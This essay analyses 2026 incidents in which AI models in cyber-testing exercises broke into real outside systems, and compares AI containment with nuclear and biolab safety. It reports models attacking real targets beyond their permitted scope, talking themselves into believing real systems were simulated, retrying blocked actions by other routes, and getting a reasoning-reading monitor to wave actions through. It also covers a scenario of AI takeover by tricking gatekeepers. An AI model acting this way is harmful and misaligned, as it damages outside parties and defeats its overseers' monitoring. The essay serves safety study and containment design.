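Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed hacking incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw, according to Bloomberg. Irregular attributes the disclosures to one underlying issue, which it traces to a single exercise. That fits the name clash, because models from several customers attacked the same real website. But the open internet connection must have extended beyond that exercise, since Anthropic's models used it in four. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* confirms that Irregular built all four.

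This was a common-cause failure that affected several companies. Suppose each testing firm has a 1 in 10 chance of leaving a connection open in a given year. If four developers each hire a different firm and the errors are independent, all four will be exposed in one year out of 10,000 on average, compared with one year in 10 if they share a firm.

Sharing a firm also has advantages. When four developers share one, the chance that at least one developer is exposed is 10%, compared with 34% when they use separate firms, and a single repair protects them all. But the developers' separate use of Irregular could not serve as four independent checks. Each had transcripts of its own models' runs that might have revealed the fault, but apparently nobody spotted it until Anthropic went looking.

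METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that an initial scan of its own tests found no evidence of models hacking outsiders (METR, 2026). That is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic's initial scan missed an incident.

### How often models got out

Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real system:

6 / 141,006 ≈ 0.0000426, or about 4 in 100,000

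If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one break-in during 10,000 runs is:

1 − (1 − 0.0000426)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.35

Irregular's figure of fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations is compatible with this. Testing a single model takes thousands of runs, so a developer that tests several models a year would soon reach 10,000. But with only six cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 9.3 in 100,000, even if the runs were independent. That gives a 14% to 60% chance of at least one case in 10,000 runs.

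The six runs were not independent, because four of them took place in the same exercise and hit the same company. If those four count as one incident, there were three incidents in July's review, and the chance of another in 10,000 runs falls to 19%.

Both calculations also assume that every run carried the same risk, but the risk depended on the setup. Suppose, for illustration, that only 1,000 of the 141,006 runs had the open connection. The rate would then be 6 in 1,000 for those runs and zero for the rest. Another 10,000 runs would produce no break-ins of this kind in a properly sealed environment and about 60 in the faulty one, so the 35% chance is wrong for both. A developer needs to know how often testers leave a connection open, and six runs that share one fault provide very little evidence of that.

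The July count was also incomplete. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search the transcripts, and the search missed a set in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic found this set in August while gathering material for METR. It contained the January incident. That brought the total to seven runs.

It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses. A Claude model reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Seven runs in 481 million is one in 69 million, a rate almost 3,000 times lower than July's. Irregular's exercises were just as dangerous as before, but the rate fell because the new total included training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking.

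### The dispute over the cause

In July Anthropic judged the incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test, and an alignment failure is a model acting against its developers' intentions. Anthropic argued that it had ordered the models to attack and had told them that nothing was real. Such exercises often include realistic details, so a company that looked real was weak evidence that the target was real. Anthropic also found it encouraging that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped once it recognised that a target was real.

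By the end of August Anthropic had changed its view. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames both a failure of operational security and the models' behaviour. On 9 September Anthropic published the evidence and described two problems: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even though this could cause harm. It also admitted that in July it had relied too much on what the models said they believed.

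*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, repeats Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later backed away from that explanation.

Most of the new evidence came from replays, in which researchers took the transcript of an incident up to a chosen point, sometimes edited it, and let the model continue. They also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the computer outputs from its run, one at a time. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as signs of a real system, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly identified only 1% as such during the run. It could evidently recognise the real internet, but after hours of work on the exercise it explained the signs away.

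Mythos 5 might not have stopped even if it had recognised that the system was real. In replays, researchers added evidence that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned the plan only when it received an explicit message that the machine was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

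Opus 4.7, by contrast, usually acknowledged that the company was real but assumed the organisers had arranged for it to take part. More proof that the company was real made no difference. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the share of replays in which the model interacted with the site from about 69% to 23%, and a direct prohibition from the people running the test reduced it to zero.

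The replays also undercut July's most encouraging observation, that the research model had backed off. When researchers restarted the model from that point, it backed off again in only about 5.5% of attempts. Anthropic now thinks the original outcome may have been lucky.

Researchers can replay an AI incident with other models to see what they would do with the same information, but no one could test other crews this way after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it held back in about 23% of replays. All eight other Claude models in the comparison held back more often, and Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 did so every time, so that incident depended heavily on the model. The research model's incident depended more on the situation, because Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 almost never held back at the point where it turned to machines near its target. The replays cover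 only the next step and start from another model's earlier decisions, so they don't show what each model would have done from the beginning.

Irregular still thinks the clash of names reveals little about any particular model, because the real website was so poorly protected that most leading models could break into it. The weak protection explains how the models could break in, but not why Opus 4.7 chose to attack a company it recognised as real. Lahav is right that the models did not defeat a working barrier, and Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. The incidents required the open connection, but most runs stayed inside the simulation. A setup error also cannot explain why Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in the UK AI Security Institute's July tests, where internet access was deliberate, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI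 cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges.

Anthropic sells the models, so its July explanation suited its commercial interests. Its September findings reflect badly on its own products, which makes them more credible, but Anthropic's own researchers produced them and relied heavily on AI models to classify the results.

An outside investigation by METR could settle some of this. METR signed an agreement to study the incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. Its other work on Anthropic that autumn doesn't answer these questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) draws only on the company's August risk report. METR's November report on how Anthropic uses AI in its research is also separate from the investigation, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its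 own development?* (The Indian Express).

### Repeating the behaviour in simulations

Four incidents are too few to show how a model usually behaves, so Anthropic built simulations of similar situations. In one, the model had to solve a capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. In another, completing an ordinary programming task required testing or breaking the boundary around the model.

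| Share of runs with | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag exercise | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| An attempt to cross the boundary in the programming task | 59% | 15% | 0% |

The capture-the-flag figures come from 150 runs, which is enough to show that the two newer models did better than Mythos 5, but not which of the two was safer. The programming results suggest that the problem also occurs when a model has not been told to attack.

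The figures don't measure how often a model would attack a real organisation. Another AI system ran the simulations and actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often a model in normal use faces an impossible task with unclear limits. In every run where a model did severe harm, it had also described at least part of the situation as fake, which was correct because the run was a simulation. A model that behaves badly only when it correctly recognises a test is less worrying than one that convinces itself a real company is a test, and these figures can't fully separate the two.

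They can still help with a rough comparison. Suppose a connection is open in one run out of 1,000, and half of those runs involve an impossible exercise. If the model does harm in 82% of the runs with both conditions, there will be about 4 incidents in 10,000 runs. At 31%, there will be about 1.6 incidents. A check that finds nine out of ten open connections before the test begins would reduce the first figure from about 4 to 0.4, without any change to the model.

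Newer models may be improving quickly. In a November test that used deliberately weakened environments, Mythos 5 misused forbidden resources in 25.8% of scenarios, while the newest models did so in 0.6% to 1.6%, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026).

### When the contained system uses the opening

Nobody meant to connect the exercises to the internet, so the setup error was non-adversarial. But unlike the virus in Pirbright's drain, a model can keep trying new routes. If each action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding an open connection, a run of ten actions has a 1% chance of finding it, and a run of 2,000 has an 86% chance. The Mythos 5 run lasted about 1,900 actions.

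Models also seem to look hardest when a test is going badly. In three of the four incidents, the model had failed to reach its target or to find the flag there. When researchers replayed Mythos 5's run with a filter that blocked dangerous actions, the model often tried a similar action by another route, as a human attacker does when blocked.

Some checks can also fail because of what the model writes. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's claims that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Swain and Guttmann warned of this dependence between worker and checker, and it was worse here because Mythos 5's mistaken explanation made its actions look acceptable.

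In other respects the models did not behave like determined intruders. Anthropic found no sign that they had goals beyond the exercise, tried to hide what they had done or worked with other models. Written rules also had some effect. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder to attack only the named systems came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier.

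The setup error can therefore be an accident even though its consequences are adversarial. Records of human error are a reasonable guide to how often someone will leave a connection open, but a poor guide to what happens next, because the AI system may test the remaining barriers thousands of times in a single run.

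## Which lessons carry over to AI containment facilities

Several AI models looked for a way out of containment in 2026, which reactor fuel and viruses don't do. That difference matters a great deal, but some other differences make an AI system easier to contain than these older hazards.

| | Reactor | Pathogen laboratory | AI facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| What remains after a power cut | Fuel that keeps producing heat | Live pathogens, possibly without the air pressure that holds them in | Stored files, but no computation |
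| Can the hazard copy itself? | No | Yes, in a living host | Yes, if it can reach its own files and suitable computers |
| Can it search for gaps? | No | No | Yes |
| How soon do people notice a release? | Usually within hours, from instruments | Often after days or weeks, when someone falls ill | After minutes or months, depending on the monitoring |
| Can people recall it? | No, though much of it decays | Rarely, though quarantine or culling can end an outbreak | They can stop a model on their own computers, but not a copy elsewhere |
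| How often does the facility change? | Over years | Over months or years | Constantly, with new models and software |

The constant change makes a record without failures less useful, because the rule of three assumes that every run tests the same system. A developer that changes its model or its network every 500 runs can show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 170, unless it can argue that the old runs still count. Nuclear operators have this problem less often because they may run the same reactor for decades.

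### Natural disasters at data centres

Losing electricity is one of the worst things that can happen to a reactor, because the fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown and can melt if the cooling pumps stop, as it did at Fukushima Daiichi. An AI system stops computing once its backup batteries and generators run out, and no equipment has to keep running after that to contain it.

In March 2021 a fire in Strasbourg, France, destroyed an OVHcloud data centre and damaged the one beside it. Millions of websites went offline, and some customers lost data permanently because their backups were on the same site. In September 2025 a lithium-ion battery caught fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, while workers were moving batteries away from the servers as a safety measure. More than 600 government systems went offline, and civil servants lost 858 terabytes of files that had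 no backup elsewhere.

In both cases, the harm was lost data and services. Nobody has reported a natural event that released a contained AI system, but the record is short because models that could make much use of a gap in containment are recent.

The Strasbourg fire also showed that cutting the power can be difficult. The site had no single switch to do this, and crews needed about three hours, according to the local fire service. A developer that counts on a power cut as its last barrier should therefore install such a switch and test it.

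A disaster may also disable some equipment and leave the rest running. If the monitoring runs in a different building from the model, a flood in that building could stop the monitoring while the model keeps running. A fail-safe design would prevent this by stopping the model whenever the monitoring stops. If the monitoring is down for 0.1% of the year, the developer would lose about nine hours of work, during which the model could otherwise have run unwatched. That is a small loss, but engineers who keep losing work may look for a way round the fail-safe, as people do with other interlocks.

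Automatic transfer between sites is another possible way out of containment. Many cloud services restart a job at a second site when the first one fails. If the second site has looser network rules, a storm could move a model from a sealed environment to one with an internet connection, even if all the equipment worked as designed. Staff might not discover the difference in rules until the first real transfer. They could avoid the problem by barring contained models from automatic transfer and accepting the delay in restarting them.

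Off-site backups protect data but make it harder to contain. The losses at Strasbourg and Daejeon are good reasons to keep a copy far away, but each copy of a dangerous model is one more thing to guard, perhaps in a building that wasn't designed for it. Developers can reduce the risk by encrypting the copy and keeping the key somewhere else. They can also ask, as Kletz would, whether they need the copy.

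Emergencies also bring in people who don't normally have access. Electronic locks often release in a fire so that people can get out. Contractors arrive, and engineers may open temporary connections to repair systems from home. Strict security can also slow repairs. When a faulty command cut Facebook's data centres off from the internet in October 2021, the company's engineers lost time getting through the security at their own buildings. After a delay like that, managers may want to loosen the rules.

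No AI developer has reported an escape by any of these routes, so their likelihood is unknown. Staff can still look for the routes without knowing how often floods happen, much as engineers can find a cliff edge from a plant's drawings. For example, staff can switch off the monitoring during a harmless run and check whether the model stops.

### A fault tree for an AI catastrophe

Natural disasters would be a small part of a full risk assessment for AI. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a much larger disaster, in which an artificial superintelligence takes control from humanity and causes a global catastrophe. They define a superintelligence as an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In their scenario people build a "seed AI", which improves itself until it becomes superintelligent,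 a process called takeoff. The catastrophe requires all six of these conditions:

1. Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence.
2. Someone builds a seed AI.
3. Containment fails.
4. People try to give the AI safe goals and fail, or never try.
5. The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from causing harm.

Removing any one of them prevents the catastrophe. Barrett and Baum define containment broadly, as anything that keeps the AI from gaining a decisive advantage over humanity. Their definition includes sealed computers, other AIs that police the first one, and technology that enhances human abilities so that people can keep up.

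The containment branch has two parts. The first covers limits on takeoff. These limits can fail slowly, or too quickly for people to intervene. Either kind of failure can come from more hardware, better hardware or better software. The second part covers containment of the resulting superintelligence. This fails if the developers never used containment or if the AI escapes, for example by tricking a gatekeeper or by pretending to malfunction so that someone disables the barriers.

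Barrett and Baum are unclear about how the two parts combine. They first write that containment fails if either part fails, and then that it takes both a takeoff and a failure to contain the result. If each part independently had a 1 in 10 chance of failing, the chance that containment fails would be 19% on the first reading and 1% on the second. The second fits the scenario better, because superintelligence containment can't fail if the AI never becomes superintelligent. In the branch on safe goals, they mark two gates "AND/OR?" because they don't know which is right.

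They also left out the probabilities, which they considered too uncertain to estimate without much more research. Analysts can count how often a pump fails to start, but no AI has taken off in this sense. Some of the conditions don't have a frequency at all. Self-improvement either can produce a superintelligence or it can't, so a figure of 50% would only describe someone's confidence. The conditions are also linked, since developers who skip containment will probably take less care over the AI's goals too. Modest disagreements about each condition also lead to large differences in the total. If each of the six conditions had a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the total would be 1.6%. At 80% each, it would be 26%.

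A tree for a smaller accident would be easier to fill in. For a model to break into an outside computer during a test, someone has to leave a connection open, the model has to use it, and the monitoring has to miss this or react too late. Developers can estimate the probability of the first event by auditing their test environments, and of the other two by running simulations. The result would help them decide what to repair first, though it would not be the probability of a catastrophe.

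### The case for borrowing from older industries

Many AI accidents may have familiar causes. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) treats accidents within organisations as one of four main sources of catastrophic risk from AI, and draws on the *Challenger*, Chernobyl and Sverdlovsk accidents. In one of its examples, someone tidying up code at OpenAI accidentally reversed the sign of the reward used to train a language model. The model learned to write offensive text, and training continued overnight because the researchers were asleep.

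An alarm or automatic stop could have limited the effects of that mistake, as it could in a chemical plant. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend layered defences, internal audits and a strong safety culture. The setup error behind the 2026 breaches supports their view, because it began with a misunderstanding between two companies, like the one between the tenants at Pirbright.

The safety case is the most ambitious practice AI developers have borrowed. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), developers should be able to explain why they think their most advanced systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Safety cases put the burden of proof on the developer. They also suit a fast-changing technology, because regulators don't have to write a new rule for every design.

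### Two objections

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, agree that safety cases can help, but think AI researchers use the term without following much of the method. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. In established practice, engineers start one when they begin developing a system and update it until the system goes out of service. AI researchers have mostly written theirs after training a model, to justify releasing it. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aerospace, where a system is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument.

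Feakins and colleagues also find faults in the arguments. In one published example, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack is followed by evidence, with no reasoning to connect the two. Another proposal has a separate safety case for the first stage of training, which makes it harder to see how early decisions affect later risks. The same proposal implies that arguments about an organisation's culture are relevant only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues suggest the opposite, because people understand so little of how the most capable systems work.

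Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that has become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. The Nimrod fleet had a recently completed safety case, but it had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. AI developers could easily make the same mistake about a model they want to release. These criticisms suggest that developers should borrow more of the method from older industries rather than less.

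A hazard that can search for gaps is a more serious difficulty, because the usual arithmetic behind defence in depth no longer holds. If three independent barriers each stop 99 attempts in 100, a hazard that gets only one chance at each has a one-in-a-million chance of passing all three. A model that can try each barrier 500 times, and keeps its progress after passing each one, has a 98% chance. That chance is even higher if the model learns from its failures.

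The probabilities can be multiplied again if the first blocked attempt ends the run. The model then has to pass all three barriers on its first try, so its chance of escape returns to one in a million per run, or about 1% over 10,000 runs. This is why stopping a model quickly is so valuable. In practice the risk would be higher, because an alarm may miss a blocked attempt and barriers often share faults.

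### Stronger isolation

The most detailed account of changes since the 2026 incidents is OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), which describes new barriers around the company's training and testing. OpenAI designed them so that one compromised job or supporting service cannot, by itself, give access to the internet. Aviation regulators similarly require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. OpenAI also removed potentially vulnerable services that different jobs shared, much as the NRC made reactor owners separate their cables after the Browns Ferry fire.

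The early evidence was discouraging. On 20 September a model in training exploited a faulty setting in the system that looks up internet addresses, and gained limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* reports that the company resumed on 1 October after blocking internet access for this training. On 23 October two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, though it is better for evaluators to find them than for a model to.

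Training a model without an internet connection follows the inherent safety approach, because nothing can escape through a connection that doesn't exist. This only helps if staff confirm that there is no connection, since the companies that used Irregular's tests mistakenly believed they had none.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes that the company should not rely on isolation alone. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries or contact other models that the system should keep apart. These tests resemble Sandia's furnace tests of weapon components. But a furnace behaves much like a real fire, while today's models may miss a gap that next year's models will find.

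### Time limits for stopping a model

The August changes also set time limits. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. If the activity looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they should pause the work. At Bhopal, by contrast, an operator saw the pressure rising and assumed that nothing was wrong.

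An hour is long enough for harmful code to reach other systems, though. Mythos 5's harmful code was publicly available for only about an hour, and it ran on 15 outside systems. The monitoring is also expensive, because it uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the systems it monitors. Managers at Bhopal switched off the refrigeration to save money, so OpenAI will need some safeguard against its managers cutting the monitoring for the same reason.

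The first stage of OpenAI's monitoring system inspects a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. This may help with a problem Anthropic found, where a monitor accepted a model's written claim that everything was simulated. Later stages read the model's reasoning, so they may still have that weakness.

By November OpenAI had a faster way to stop a model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each research job has a number, and that the software running the models checks with Control Room that the number is still valid before producing any output. Once someone cancels the number, the job gets no more output, even if the researcher's own program keeps running.

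OpenAI put Control Room in the software that runs the models, which is more uniform than the research programs, because those vary and change too often. This follows the older advice to keep a critical function separate from complicated software. Control Room is also fail-safe, because the models stop if it breaks down. In November this applied to research on the most advanced models but not yet to all other research, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

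The 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitor decides to stop the job, so a slow decision can still add an hour. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has published no independent tests of the system, and no figures for how often it has stopped a job or how many alarms were false. The best evidence for the monitoring is OpenAI's statement that it detected the September incident, but by then the model had already contacted an outside chatbot.

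### Learning from smaller failures

Airlines investigate minor incidents to prevent serious ones, and OpenAI has tried something similar. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company paused its staff's access to a model built for long tasks because the model had failed in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI then built new tests from those failures, and reports that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in real use.

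That is the most direct claim that any of these changes made a model safer, though it is the company's own assessment. The claim is plausible, because a test based on a real failure should resemble real use more closely than an invented one. But such tests can only cover failures that someone noticed. Airlines also learn from each other's incidents, so an AI developer would benefit more if its competitors published their incidents in similar detail.

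### Safety cases before training

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed making the safety argument earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and learns from rewards. OpenAI regards full safety cases as an aspiration and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings complexity that earlier models did not have.

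*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, describes several checks in the procedure. Another employee writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone finds a flaw that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security hole, staff must be ready to pause every run that depends on that case.

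The dissent report follows Ord and colleagues' advice to have a separate team argue that the danger is real. Its value depends on the writer's independence, since Swain and Guttmann's work on dependence suggests that someone who shares the training team's deadline and assumptions may overlook the same flaw. The veto resembles the rule on aircraft carriers that anyone can abort a landing, but OpenAI gives the veto only to senior leaders, who are further from the work and under more pressure to finish it.

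The proposal partly answers Feakins and colleagues' objection, because the argument now begins before a model is ready for release. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. By November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, carrying out tasks by itself, but nobody has yet shown that these documents prevent escapes.

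OpenAI's leaders later proposed limiting the hazard as well. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they want shared standards on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with companies proving that they have adequate safeguards before their models pass each limit. This is close to Kletz's advice to keep less of a dangerous substance. But the Bhopal plant exceeded its storage limit, and OpenAI's proposal leaves open who would enforce its limits.

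The limits are also difficult to measure. OpenAI wants to base them on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous while its perplexity stayed the same. Perplexity is an indirect measurement, as was the pressurizer level that misled the operators at Three Mile Island.

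### Response after containment fails

Reactor owners and governments plan evacuations, and veterinary officials prepare to isolate and slaughter infected herds. AI developers have only recently begun to describe similar plans. In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI lists incident response as one of four parts of its plan to prevent another attack. OpenAI also concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

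Under the September guidelines, staff must store records of what models did in a form nobody can alter, so that investigators can trace an incident afterwards. Researchers should look for the cause by changing parts of the training and seeing whether the behaviour returns. OpenAI also promises to tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and to publish its findings when an investigation ends. UA.News reports that OpenAI has already informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its models.

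A response plan has to start from the developer's own monitoring rather than wait for victims to raise the alarm, since the two victims Anthropic contacted in July had noticed nothing. Someone must also have the authority to contact outsiders at any hour.

Most of these measures deal with models on the developer's own computers. Control Room can stop a model only if the software running it requests permission, and software running a stolen or escaped copy on someone else's computers would not. The developer would have to cancel any passwords the model had obtained, warn the owners of systems it might attack, and ask cloud companies to look for the copy. The most capable models need a lot of specialised hardware, which limits where a copy could run and narrows the search.

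Staff need to practice such a plan. A developer could run a drill in which a harmless program stands in for the escaped model on a partner's computers, and measure how long staff take to find the program, contact the partner and shut the program down.
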